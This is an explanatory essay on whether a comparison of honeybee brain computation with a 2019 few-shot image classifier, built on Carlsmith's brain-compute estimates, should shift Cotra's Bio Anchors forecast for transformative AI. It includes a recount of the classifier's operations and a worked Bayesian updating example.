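# Whether rough comparisons of brains and machines can inform AI forecasts when the numbers are uncertain by orders of magnitude

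## The comparison and its terms

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) often begin with hardware, because computing power is easy to measure and has grown steadily. To predict when machines will gain a given ability, a forecaster also needs to know how much computing power that ability takes. For general intelligence, the obvious reference is the brain. Since the 1980s, several people have therefore estimated the brain's computing power, compared it with that of machines, and calculated when machines would catch up.

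*How Does Bee Learning Compare with Machine Learning?* (Eleni Shor, 2021) compares honeybees with an image-recognition program on a similar task, sorting pictures into categories after very few examples. Shor's central estimate is that the program needed 1,000 times less computation than the bee. But she estimated the bee's computation using a method from an estimate for the human brain, which may be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction. The question is whether someone who already has a forecast of when machines will do most of the work that people do should change it because of this result, and by how much.

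An error of a factor of 100 in the bee figure would not by itself reverse the result. If the figure is 100 times too high, the program still needs ten times less computation than the bee, and if it is 100 times too low, the program needs 100,000 times less. But the bee's computation is only one of several sources of uncertainty. The two tasks are similar but not identical, a bee's brain does much more than sort pictures, and a machine that could change an economy would have to do far more than an insect in a maze.

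### Units and the logarithmic scale

Computation here means arithmetic, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each operation is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a form like scientific notation, as digits and an exponent. FLOP measures the size of a job, and FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures the speed of a machine. A program that needs 10¹⁰ FLOP to label a picture takes one second on a machine that delivers 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) puts a graphics chip that cost about $10,000 at roughly 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, which cost about $1 billion, at roughly 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

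The unit leaves out a lot, including a computer's ability to store information and move it to the right place in time. Without that ability, its arithmetic units sit idle. Carlsmith assumes that memory and communication are adequate, so we cannot conclude from his figures alone that a particular computer could do what a brain does.

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so a factor of 1,000 is three orders of magnitude. The range Carlsmith finds plausible for the human brain, 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, spans four orders, too many for an ordinary scale to show clearly. On a metre rule with 10¹⁷ at the far end, 10¹⁵ lies one centimetre from zero and 10¹³ a tenth of a millimetre. A logarithmic scale gives equal factors equal distances, so 10¹⁵ falls in the middle of the range. The choice of scale also affects averages. The ordinary average of the two end points is about 5 × 10¹⁶, fifty times the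 logarithmic midpoint, because the larger number makes up almost all of the sum.

Logarithms also suit these estimates because analysts build them by multiplying uncertain quantities. On a logarithmic scale the multiplication becomes addition, so an error of a factor of 100 in any of them shifts the answer by two powers of ten. If the price of computation halves every two and a half years, a tenfold error shifts the forecast date by about eight years, whether the original figure was large or small.

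### Running a model, training it, and what neurons do

Running compute is the computation a finished model uses to do its job. Training compute is the computation developers use to produce the model, by putting it through an enormous number of attempts and adjusting it as they go. Training compute can be far larger than running compute. Carlsmith cites an image classifier, ResNet-152, that uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify one picture and took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, a billion times more. The bee comparison concerns running compute. It compares the computation the program uses to classify a picture with the computation the bee's brain uses while the bee chooses.

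Early forecasts considered only running compute. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec put the human brain at 10¹³ operations per second, projected that supercomputers would reach that speed around 2010, and expected human-level AI at about the same time. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, as Yudkowsky (2021) notes in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, but human-level AI did not arrive. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), offered one explanation in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, an interview with Filan (2021). She said that forecasts of this kind underestimated how much it takes to find the right program once a computer fast enough to run it exists. In machine learning, developers find the program through training.

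Neurons do not perform floating-point arithmetic, so "brain compute" means the number of FLOP/s a computer would need to match the brain's performance at its tasks. The usual method is to estimate how much arithmetic would reproduce the signalling between neurons in enough detail to preserve that performance. Cotra told Filan that, in the central case, each synapse, the junction where one neuron signals to another, accounts for one to ten FLOP whenever it fires, and it fires about once a second. The brain has about a thousand synapses for every neuron, so processing inside a neuron adds little to the total unless it requires more than a thousand times as much arithmetic as a synapse. The total for a human brain comes to about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

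Carlsmith, who trained in philosophy and consulted more than 30 experts, thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the human brain, given the right software. He puts the chance that the task requires more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at under 10%. The amount of computation that is enough to imitate how the brain works is not the minimum needed to match what it does, and a better design might need far less. So a machine that performs a task with less computation than the brain estimate, as the image classifier did in the comparison with the bee, does not contradict that estimate.

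### The chain of inference

Getting from an animal experiment to a date takes five steps.

1. Estimate the animal's brain compute, from its numbers of neurons and synapses and an assumed amount of arithmetic for each signal. Neuroscientists have no agreed value for that amount, and the plausible ones differ by orders of magnitude.
2. Find a matched task, one on which the animal and a machine can both take a test and receive comparable scores. A badly chosen task can make either side look absurd: as Shor points out, a person adding two numbers uses a few quadrillion times more computation than a desktop computer, and nobody learns anything about general intelligence from that.
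3. Divide the machine's compute by the brain's to get the compute ratio, which for the bee is 0.001. The division may charge the animal for brain activity that serves other purposes, while the machine does nothing except the task.
4. Multiply human brain compute by the ratio, so that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s becomes 10¹² for a machine with comparable abilities. A ratio found with one insect and one visual task may not hold for a much larger brain and much broader work.
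5. Convert the result into a date, by estimating what it would cost to train a model of that size and when a developer could afford it. Prices, spending and algorithms may depart from their past trends, or something other than computation, such as suitable training data, may hold developers back.

At the last step, giving the bee ratio full weight in Cotra's forecast moved its median from about 2050 to about 2035, but Shor advised her readers to move only as far as 2045.

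Some errors in this chain cancel because steps one and four both use a brain estimate. Shor assumed that a bee's neurons and synapses take as much compute to imitate as a human's. Suppose that the assumed arithmetic per signal is 100 times too high for both. Correcting it divides the bee's brain compute by 100, which raises the ratio from 0.001 to 0.1. It also lowers the human figure from 10¹⁵ to 10¹³ FLOP/s, so the product is still 10¹² FLOP/s. The estimated size of the machine therefore depends on how many times larger the human brain is than the bee's.

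An error that applies only to the bee does not cancel. There is some evidence that smaller animals see at a finer resolution in time, which suggests that bee synapses may fire faster than human ones. If they do, the calculation understates the bee's computation. A poor match between the tasks does not cancel either. So the well-known uncertainty about how much arithmetic a synapse is equivalent to, which accounts for much of the factor of 100, may weaken this inference less than uncertainties that nobody has quantified.

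### Bio Anchors

Shor set out to adjust the forecast in Cotra's 2020 draft report, *Forecasting Transformative AI from Biological Anchors*, generally known as Bio Anchors. A biological anchor is a biological quantity, such as brain compute, that serves as a starting estimate for what a machine will need. Cotra wrote the report to help Open Philanthropy decide how to spend its money. She told Filan that the foundation wanted to know whether there was a good case that transformative AI could plausibly arrive within 10 to 20 years. If there was, it would put more resources into AI risk and could make more specific bets, since the institutions and methods involved might already be recognisable.

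In the report, transformative AI means AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra's working definition is AI that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the world economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. According to a 2022 outline of the report by the research institute Epoch AI, she narrowed the question to one she could calculate, which was the year in which a project could obtain enough computation to train one model that would have this effect once many copies of it were running.

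Comparing machines with brains by their computation gives forecasters something they can count. The alternative, Cotra told Filan, is to extrapolate from what AI could do in past decades, but people cannot agree on how to measure that progress. Some count the share of jobs that machines have automated and conclude that the goal is a thousand years off, while others observe that machines can already see, hear and handle language and conclude that it is close.

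Her calculation starts from the human brain at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and adds one order of magnitude for a transformative model built with the methods of 2020. She reasoned that human designs tend to be a couple of orders of magnitude less efficient than natural ones, but lowered the estimate by one order because such a model need not do everything a brain does. As evidence that brains and models are roughly on a par, she claimed that computer vision models were about as capable as bees at visual tasks while using a similar amount of computation. Shor later examined this claim.

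Cotra used six anchors, rather than one, to get from running compute to training compute. Three of them, the neural network anchors, assume a model that takes roughly as much compute to run as a brain, and extrapolate from existing models how much compute it would take to train. They differ in the "horizon", the length of time a model must act before anyone can tell whether it did well. Epoch AI reports the medians below.

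| Anchor | What training would take | Median training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computation of one human brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ |
| Neural network, short horizon | Feedback after one second to about 17 minutes | 10³² |
| Genome | Brain-like running compute, with as many adjustable values in the model as there are bytes in the human genome | 10³³ |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback after about 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ |
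| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback after about 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ |
| Evolution | All the computation in nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ |

Cotra gave the three neural network anchors a combined 65% of the weight, the genome and evolution anchors 10% each, and the lifetime anchor 5%. She kept the last 10% for the possibility that all six are far too low. The combined distribution spans about 22 orders of magnitude. Every anchor depends on brain compute, directly or indirectly, and she told Filan it was the most important parameter to get right.

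The other side of the calculation is how much computation a developer can afford. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years, and that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years. She also assumed that spending on the largest training runs would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest country's GDP. According to Epoch AI, the calculation gave a probability of about 8% for transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The exact median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid false precision. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander wrote that this date no longer seemed plausible, and mainly blamed her estimate of algorithmic progress.

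Readers of Bio Anchors disagreed about what such a calculation can support. Alexander wrote in *Biological Anchors* (2022) that it justifies a small update. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy at the time, argued in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that it yields only bounds, such as a date by which the absence of transformative AI would be surprising. Yudkowsky thought it gives no information about timing, because nobody knows how much computation a mind requires at a given state of knowledge about how to build one.

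## A worked comparison: honeybees and an image classifier

Cotra's claim about bees and computer vision models was a small piece of evidence in a very long report. Shor checked it as an intern at Open Philanthropy. She needed a task that researchers had already given to both bees and machines, a score for each, and a count of the operations each used per answer. She took the scores from published experiments but had to estimate both counts herself. The machine's count matters almost as much as the bee's.

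### Why this task

Shor chose few-shot image classification, in which the learner sees a few labelled pictures, say two cats, two lambs and two pigs, and then has to label a new one. Researchers describe these tasks by the number of labels ("ways") and the number of examples of each ("shots"), so this example is three-way and two-shot.

A learner can hardly work out the categories from so few examples alone. It must either use knowledge from related tasks or have learned how to learn quickly, which machine-learning researchers call meta-learning. Shor argues that the task is relevant because a model with strong meta-learning could learn economically important tasks in the same way, and so have a transformative effect.

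Prior knowledge makes the task hard to judge. A program that has memorised thousands of similar pictures will score well without learning anything quickly. Developers control what a program has seen, but nobody knows how much evolution has built into a bee. A task far removed from a bee's life would lessen that problem, but there is no reason to expect a brain to be efficient at something it never evolved to do. Shor's impression was that sorting photographs of flowers and landscapes falls somewhere between the extremes. She admitted that the theoretical case for the task was "not very strong" and that she chose it mainly because people who study bees and people who build classifiers had both worked on it.

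Her search for a bee experiment was informal too. She started from two reviews of bee vision and followed their citations. In one experiment, bees told symmetrical figures from asymmetrical ones with about 85% accuracy, but she thought this task too easy compared with the usual tests for machines. In another, bees learned to recognise human faces, but they needed more than a few examples. An experiment with paintings by Monet and Picasso was close to what she wanted, but she preferred one that Shaowu Zhang and colleagues published in 2004, because its pictures were more like those in machine-learning datasets.

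### The bees in the maze

Zhang and colleagues trained honeybees to fly through a maze of three chambers. A bee saw a sample picture at the entrance and flew through a hole in it into the second chamber. From there it could see four pictures through a transparent wall, at the back of the third chamber, each with a tube in the middle. The tube in the matching picture led to sugar water. The researchers counted the first tube the bee landed on as its choice.

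The four pictures showed a star-shaped flower, a round flower, a plant stem and a landscape. During training, one of them was always the same as the sample, so the bees learned only to match identical pictures. After about 80 rewarded visits each, they chose the matching picture about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

The researchers then tested the bees on a new set of pictures. One of the four options was still identical to the sample, and the bees did as well as before. Shor's comparison relies on a harder test, in which the sample was a familiar picture but the options were four different pictures, one from each category, so none matched the sample exactly. No one had trained the bees to sort by category, but they still chose the picture from the sample's category about 60% of the time.

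Zhang and colleagues kept moving the correct picture so the bees could not learn its location. When all the pictures were identical, the bees chose at random, which shows that they were not following the smell of the sugar. In a separate test, the bees learned to tell apart two pictures from the same category, so they had been grouping pictures whose differences they could see.

The bees scored no better with identical pictures than with pictures of the same kind, and Shor suspected that poor eyesight was the reason. She estimated that a bee's eye resolves about 100 by 100 points across its whole field of view. She calculated from the maze's dimensions that each picture on the far wall covered only about 20 by 20 of those points, so a bee would see a landscape as about 400 coloured squares. If she is right, the 60% score mostly reflects how much the bees could see from the second chamber,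 and they may be better learners than it suggests.

### The classifier

Shor looked for a machine test with similarly coarse pictures and found CIFAR-FS, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in 100 categories. Developers train a program on 64 of the categories, use 16 to adjust its settings and test it on the other 20, so the test contains only kinds of object that are new to the program. In the five-way, one-shot version, the program receives one labelled picture from each of five categories and then labels further pictures from those categories. Random guessing would label about 20% of them correctly.

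The bees chose among four options and the program among five. To make their scores comparable, Shor imagined a classifier made of separate yes-or-no detectors, one for each label, all with the same error rate. Such a classifier that scored 60% with four options would score about 55% with five. A cruder method gives 53%. At 60%, the bees chose the right picture 4.5 times as often as the average wrong one, so if a fifth picture attracted them as much as the other wrong ones did, they would be right 4.5 times in 8.5.

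The programs on the list that Shor consulted all did better than this, scoring from about 70% to 90%. She chose the lowest-scoring program, which reached 72.8% and came from *Meta-Learning with Differentiable Convex Optimization* (Lee, Maji and colleagues, 2019). Shor thought the real gap was smaller than the difference in scores, since the two kinds of flower looked very alike. The program also had about two and a half times as many pixels.

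In the program, a neural network called ResNet-12 turns each picture into a long list of numbers, its features, and a much simpler component uses the labelled examples to draw boundaries between the five categories. Lee and colleagues trained the network on 60 rounds of 1,000 practice tasks, each built from randomly chosen categories, and adjusted it so that boundaries drawn from a few examples would also hold for other pictures. A bee had about 80 rewarded visits. Shor regarded this difference as an important advantage for the bees. She thought that what a bee does in the maze is less like training than like how GPT-3, a 2020 language model, picks up a task from examples in its input. The comparison leaves out all of the program's training.

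Lee and colleagues gave no figure for the computation per picture, so Shor worked one out from ResNet-18, a similar network that needs about 5 × 10⁸ FLOP for a picture of 112 by 112 pixels. She assumed that computation rises in proportion to the number of layers and the number of pixels:

5 × 10⁸ × (12/18) × (32/112)² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁷ FLOP

Her own line has 122 instead of 112, apparently a typing error, and gives 2 × 10⁷, which she used from then on. The error makes little difference.

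This was a small program trained on a single collection of images, and later programs work differently. *Semantic Prompt for Few-Shot Image Recognition* (2023) reached 82% on the same test by also giving the program the name of each category, as encoded by a language model. Without the names, the same network scored 72%, no better than Lee's, so the extra ten points came from what the language model had learned elsewhere. Bees get no such help, so a newer program can classify images better and still be less comparable to a bee.

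Programs have also become more efficient. In the same 2023 comparison, a program that used no names scored 78% with about a twentieth of the computation listed for Lee's network. Shor's ratio therefore applies to a program from 2019. Designers can keep reducing the computation a machine needs, but the figure for the bee changes only when someone revises the estimate.

### The bee's computation

Shor applied Carlsmith's method for the human brain to the honeybee brain, which has about a million neurons and a billion synapses. She used his values for a single neuron and a single synapse, assuming that bee neurons work much as human ones do.

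1. Each synapse fires about 0.3 times a second, and reproducing one firing takes 10 FLOP. A billion synapses come to 3 × 10⁹ FLOP/s.
2. Each neuron combines its inputs and either fires or stays silent. Reproducing this takes 10⁴ FLOP/s per neuron, or 10¹⁰ FLOP/s for a million of them.
3. The total is 1.3 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, and about three quarters of it comes from step 2.
4. Only part of the brain works on the task. Shor counted the mushroom bodies, which contain about a third of the neurons and which she understood to do most of the visual processing and learning. That leaves about 4 × 10⁹ FLOP/s.
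5. A choice takes about five seconds, so one choice costs about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP.

Zhang and colleagues did not report how long a choice took, so Shor settled on five seconds "somewhat arbitrarily". In a ten-minute test, about ten bees made two visits each, or one visit every 30 seconds, but that interval includes time between visits and time spent flying through the maze. The estimate of the bee's computation is proportional to the time assumed for a choice, so using one second would cut it to a fifth and using fifteen would triple it.

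Dividing 2 × 10¹⁰ by the program's 2 × 10⁷ gives her factor of 1,000.

### The result at the extremes

Carlsmith gave a range for each of the three values Shor borrowed, and Shor used a central figure from each range. The table shows her calculation repeated with all three values at the bottom of their ranges and then at the top. The numbers of neurons and synapses, the five seconds and the program's 2 × 10⁷ FLOP stay the same.

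| | Lowest | Central | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firings per synapse per second | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| FLOP per firing | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| FLOP/s per neuron for deciding whether to fire | 10² | 10⁴ | 10⁶ |
| Whole brain, FLOP/s | 2 × 10⁸ | 1.3 × 10¹⁰ | 1.1 × 10¹² |
| Counted third, FLOP/s | 7 × 10⁷ | 4 × 10⁹ | 4 × 10¹¹ |
| One choice, FLOP | 3 × 10⁸ | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 2 × 10¹² |
| Bee's computation divided by the program's | 17 | 1,000 | 90,000 |
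| The same, if 0.3% of the counted third does the task | 0.05 | 3 | 280 |

The bee uses more computation than the program across the whole range, from about 17 to about 90,000 times more. Both ends are unlikely, since each requires three uncertain values to be off in the same direction.

The last row changes a different assumption. Shor counted all of the mushroom bodies' computation during those five seconds toward classification, although they also process smells, memories and much else. In comparing humans with image classifiers, Carlsmith supposed that classification uses between 0.3% and 10% of the visual cortex, and Shor suggested that the same percentages could apply to the mushroom bodies. In the lowest case, at 10%, the bee uses 1.7 times as much computation as the program. At 0.3%, it uses about a twentieth as much.

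Shor wrote, however, that even Carlsmith's lowest estimates leave bees an order of magnitude less efficient, and she took some confidence from this. She gave no calculation. An order of magnitude agrees with the 17 in the table, which counts all of the mushroom bodies, but not with the percentages she had just proposed. She added that the bees' lower accuracy counts against them, but that difference would have to be worth a factor of 200 in computation to turn a bee that uses 20 times less computation than the classifier into one that is ten times less efficient, and nothing in her study supports so large an allowance.

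### Recounting the program's operations

The figure for the program should be the more reliable one, since the program's design is public. Shor noted that calculating it directly from Lee's description would probably give a more accurate answer, but she did not know how.

Each layer of the network passes small filters over the picture. At every position, a filter does nine multiplications per input channel, one for each value in a three-by-three patch. The second layer has 64 input channels and 64 filters and works at the full 32 by 32 pixels, so it needs 9 × 64 × 64 × 1,024 multiplications, or about 3.8 × 10⁷. That is already more than Shor's figure for the entire network. All twelve layers together need about 5 × 10⁸, roughly 25 times her estimate.

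*Semantic Prompt for Few-Shot Image Recognition* lists Lee's network at 3.5 × 10⁹, which is the right number for images of 84 by 84 pixels. Scaling it down to 32 by 32 gives 5 × 10⁸, the same as the earlier figure.

Shor's starting point was sound. *Visformer* (2021), a paper on another design for vision networks, lists ResNet-18 at 1.8 × 10⁹ FLOP. That is the usual figure for pictures 224 pixels wide, and a quarter of it is close to her starting figure of 5 × 10⁸. Her scaling caused the error, because ResNet-18 shrinks a picture sharply before most of its layers process it and Lee's network does not. Lee's network is also no smaller than ResNet-18, even though it has fewer layers. It has 12.5 million adjustable values, against 11.7 million in ResNet-18.

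With the corrected figure, the bee uses about 40 times more computation than the program.

The comparison also favours the program because a bee looks at a sample and four options before it chooses, whereas Shor counted the program's computation for only one picture. A program doing the bees' task would have to process up to five pictures for each choice, which would reduce the ratio of the bee's computation to the program's to about eight. All these counts customarily treat a multiplication and the addition after it as one operation. Counting them separately would halve the ratio again.

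Other changes would favor the program. A commenter on Shor's post pointed out that engineers can often cut a network's computation by a factor of ten, with little loss of accuracy, by storing its numbers less precisely or skipping those close to zero. But Lee and colleagues tested the network as they described it, so the 72.8% figure applies to that version.

After the recount, the central estimate still has the program using less computation than the bee, but by a factor of 40 instead of 1,000. With the lowest values for the bee and all of the mushroom bodies counted, the bee uses slightly less than the program. An error of a factor of 100 in the bee's figure, which could not have reversed the original result, could easily reverse this one.

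### A simulated bee with very few neurons

More recent work on bee vision is relevant to how much of the brain the task needs. *A neuromorphic model of active vision* (*eLife*, 2025) describes a simulation of the path from a bee's eye to its mushroom bodies. The simulated bee flies sideways past a pattern and takes five overlapping snapshots of it. Signals from 5,625 light receptors pass through three layers of the optic lobe, which have 625, 250 and 50 neurons. The third layer, the lobula, sends signals to the mushroom body, where rewards and punishments adjust the connections to a single output neuron. That neuron's firing rate determines the bee's choice.

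Before any rewarded training, the researchers exposed the network to 50,000 short sequences cut from photographs of flowers and natural scenes. Each lobula neuron came to respond to edges at a particular angle moving in a particular direction. The simulated bees could then tell a plus sign from a multiplication sign at least 96% of the time if they scanned only the lower half of the pattern. Simulated bees that did not move were right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The network also learned to tell one human face from another.

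The researchers then reduced the number of lobula neurons. With 36 neurons, the network still performed above chance on every task they tried, including the faces. With 16, it could handle the simpler patterns but not the faces.

The figure of 36 refers to one layer. The three layers of the original optic lobe have a total of 925 neurons. At Shor's central rate of 10⁴ FLOP/s per neuron, running them for five seconds would take about 5 × 10⁷ FLOP, about 400 times less than she attributed to the bee. This excludes the neurons of the mushroom body, so the full total is higher. Even so, the estimate suggests that a share as low as 0.3% is not absurd for a simple visual choice.

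However, the tasks were easier than Zhang's, because the simulated bees chose between two patterns, while Zhang's bees had to distinguish four categories of natural picture. The network also failed to recognise how differently angled stripes were arranged across the four quarters of a pattern, which real bees can do. The researchers attributed this failure to the network's short and rigid scanning movement. A network that could do everything Zhang's bees did might need many more neurons.

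The simulation also gives a reason to question Shor's choice of region. In *A neuromorphic model of active vision*, the optic lobes extract the features and the mushroom body learns which of them lead to a reward. Nearly all the computation in Lee's program goes into extracting features, so its closest counterpart in the bee lies largely outside the region that Shor counted. Even counting the whole brain, however, would raise the bee's figure by no more than a factor of three.

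Using such a simulation to lower the bee's figure has another problem. A small simulation that matches a bee does show that the bee's brain compute for that task is small. But the simulation is a computer program, so comparing it with Lee's classifier means comparing two pieces of software, and the ratio depends on how well each was designed.

### What Shor concluded

Shor had expected the bees to need less computation than the program, and her result moved her towards earlier dates for transformative AI. Her naive calculation divides Carlsmith's range for the human brain, 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, by 1,000, so a transformative model would need between 10¹⁰ and 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. She called this "somewhat smaller" than Cotra's central estimate of 10¹⁶, but the middle of her range, 10¹², is 10,000 times smaller. A factor of 1,000 comes from the bee comparison, and the remaining factor of ten comes from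 leaving out Cotra's tenfold increase to her own figure for the brain.

Using this lower requirement in Cotra's forecasting model, with everything else at Cotra's best guesses, moved the median from about 2050 to about 2035. Shor tentatively advised going only a third of the way, to 2045, because she was uncertain about the whole comparison. Lee and colleagues had optimised their program for the task, but bees had neither evolved nor trained for it, and Shor had examined only one of the many things bees can do. The recount of the program's operations is another reason for caution, because a ratio of 40 raises the middle of the range to about 2.5 × 10¹³ FLOP/s and would make the naive shift in the date smaller.

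She also concluded that the result somewhat validates the use of biological anchors. The gap of three orders of magnitude between bee and program is not much larger than the two orders of uncertainty in the brain estimate. If the gap had been much wider, she argued, forecasts that start from brains would have looked much more doubtful. By that reasoning, the recount strengthens her claim about the method because it narrows the gap, but the narrower gap also weakens her case for an earlier date.

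## How far an uncertain comparison should move a forecast

Shor advised her readers to move their forecasts a third of the way towards the date her result implied. She chose that fraction by judgement, but statisticians have a rule for calculating one from how unsure the forecaster was beforehand and how large an error the new result may contain. The factor of 100 in Carlsmith's brain estimate is only part of that possible error, and it has no bearing on how unsure the forecaster was beforehand.

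### The updating rule

The rule is simplest when both uncertainties follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, on a logarithmic scale. The curve peaks at the mean, and its standard deviation gives its width. About 68% of the probability lies within one standard deviation of the mean and about 95% within two. The variance is the square of the standard deviation. The quantity here is the log ratio, the base-ten logarithm of the compute ratio. A log ratio of −3 means the machine needs a thousandth as much computation as the brain, and +1 means it needs ten times as much.

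The forecaster starts with a prior for the log ratio. A measurement then gives her the true value plus an error, which is as likely to be positive as negative. She should update as follows:

update weight = prior variance ÷ (prior variance + error variance)

new mean = old mean + update weight × (measurement − old mean)

This follows from Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior probability of each possible true value by the probability of getting the measurement if that value were correct. A normal distribution is proportional to the exponential of minus the squared distance from its mean, divided by twice its variance. Multiplying two such curves adds their exponents, and the sum has the same squared form, so the posterior is also normal. Its mean is the average of the prior mean and the measurement, each weighted by one over its variance. Its variance is the prior variance multiplied by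 (1 − update weight).

GiveWell, which evaluates charities, applied this rule to estimates of how much good a charity does per dollar. These estimates also vary by large factors and come from multiplying guesses. GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) says that a donor can take an estimate almost literally if its error is small enough, and should almost ignore it if the error is large enough. GiveWell's published derivation uses height as an example. Men's heights have a mean of 69 inches and a standard deviation of 3, and someone measures two men with an instrument whose error has a standard deviation of 30 inches. It reads 100 inches for Allan and 20 for Bob. The update weight is only 0.01, so the best estimates are 69.3 inches for Allan and 68.5 for Bob.

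Now suppose the same instrument measures trees, whose heights have a standard deviation of 300 inches. The weight rises to 0.99, so we can treat the readings as almost exact. How much an error of 30 inches matters depends on how much the heights vary. Similarly, if a compute ratio has an error of two orders of magnitude, it gets a weight of 0.8 from a forecaster whose prior has a standard deviation of four orders, and 0.06 from one whose prior has a standard deviation of half an order. Someone who dismisses the bee comparison because the brain figures are so uncertain is implicitly claiming that they already knew the answer much more precisely.

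### What "two orders of magnitude" may mean

The phrase "uncertain by orders of magnitude" has no fixed meaning. The number of orders may be one standard deviation, or half the width of a range that should contain the truth most of the time. Carlsmith calls 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s plausible, which is two orders either side of 10¹⁵, but his summary does not give the probability that this range contains the true figure. The table shows how much the forecast depends on that probability when the forecaster's prior has a standard deviation of 1.5 orders of magnitude. For now, it treats the brain estimate as the only source of error.

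| Probability that the range contains the truth | Standard deviation | Update weight |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.0 | 0.68 |
| 80% | 1.6 | 0.48 |
| 68% | 2.0 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 3.0 | 0.20 |

Carlsmith's other probability, a chance of less than 10% that the requirement exceeds 10²¹ FLOP/s, does little to constrain the spread of the distribution. If the order of magnitude is normally distributed with a peak at 10¹⁵, that chance is about 0.1% with a standard deviation of 2 orders of magnitude and 10% with a standard deviation of 4.7.

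### A worked case

The prior mean comes from Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), the Bio Anchors report. Her distribution for a transformative model peaks at about 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, the time in which the model does what a person does in one second. That is one order of magnitude above her central estimate for the brain, so the prior mean of the log ratio is +1. The standard deviations in this example are illustrative. With a prior standard deviation of 1.5, she would be about 95% sure that the machine needs between 100 times less computation than a brain and 10,000 times more. The measurement is Shor's original −3. The last two columns are calculated with the human brain fixed at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

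| Standard deviation of the error | Update weight | New mean | New standard deviation | Machine's requirement (FLOP/s) | Chance that 10¹⁴ FLOP/s is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No measurement | – | +1 | 1.5 | 10¹⁶ | 9% |
| 1 | 0.69 | −1.8 | 0.8 | 2 × 10¹³ | 82% |
| 2 | 0.36 | −0.4 | 1.2 | 4 × 10¹⁴ | 32% |
| 4 | 0.12 | +0.5 | 1.4 | 3 × 10¹⁵ | 14% |

With an error of 2 orders of magnitude, the measurement may easily be wrong by a factor of 100. It still raises the chance substantially, from 9% to 32%, that a chip like Carlsmith's $10,000 one, at about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, could run a transformative model.

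Shor advised moving by five years out of 15, a weight of 0.33, which is close to the middle case. With a prior standard deviation of 1.5, that weight corresponds to an error of 2.1. The match is loose because a forecast date need not move in proportion to the log ratio, and Shor did not derive her fraction from a prior. Someone less sure beforehand, with a prior standard deviation of 3, should have moved 69% of the way on the same evidence.

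The weights also show how many measurements the prior is worth. GiveWell describes a beer-rating site that adds ten imaginary reviews to every beer, each with the site's average score of 3.66. One five-star review raises a new beer's rating to only 3.78, but a hundred raise it to 4.88. In the middle case of the table, the prior has the same weight as 1.8 comparisons with the same error as the bee comparison, so two such comparisons would together outweigh it if they were truly independent.

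A weakness of the rule is that the weight does not depend on how surprising the measurement is. If the error had a standard deviation of 1, measurements should fall within about 1.8 of the prior mean two times out of three. Shor's was 4 away, and a result at least that far off would occur about once in 38 times. With a standard deviation of 2, it would occur about once in nine. Before accepting a weight of 0.69, a forecaster who started with the smaller error should therefore suspect that she overestimated the quality of the comparison or that her prior was too narrow.

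The recount of the program's operations changes the measurement itself. A factor of 40 is a log ratio of −1.6, and in the middle case it gives a new mean of about +0.1, so the machine needs roughly as much computation as the brain. A forecaster should correct a known mistake like this in full before she weighs the result, because the update weight allows for errors whose direction she does not know.

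### Which errors cancel

Errors in the cost of imitating a neuron or a synapse largely cancel, because Shor used the same values for bees as Carlsmith used for humans. Her calculation was:

machine's requirement = human brain compute × (program's compute ÷ bee's compute)

This can be rearranged as the program's compute per second multiplied by the number of times larger the human brain is than the part of the bee's brain that does the task. Shor's program used 2 × 10⁷ FLOP for a choice that took the bee five seconds, which is 4 × 10⁶ FLOP/s. She counted a third of the bee's brain as doing the task, so if a human brain is equivalent to 100,000 bee brains, it is equivalent to 300,000 of those parts. Multiplying the two numbers gives her result of 1.2 × 10¹² FLOP/s without any assumption about the compute per neuron.

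The cancellation is exact if humans and bees have the same number of synapses per neuron. Bees have about 1,000 per neuron. Cotra estimates that the human brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, or 1,000 to 10,000 for each of its roughly 10¹¹ neurons. The table uses the less favourable figure of 10¹⁵ and sets all of Carlsmith's compute requirements and firing rates to the lowest, central and highest values that Shor used.

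| | Lowest | Central | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bee brain (FLOP/s) | 2 × 10⁸ | 1.3 × 10¹⁰ | 1.1 × 10¹² |
| Human brain (FLOP/s) | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ | 4 × 10¹⁵ | 2 × 10¹⁷ |
| Human brain ÷ bee brain | 550,000 | 310,000 | 180,000 |
| Machine's requirement (FLOP/s) | 7 × 10¹² | 4 × 10¹² | 2 × 10¹² |

The estimate for the human brain varies by a factor of about 1,800, while the machine's requirement varies by a factor of three, in the opposite direction.

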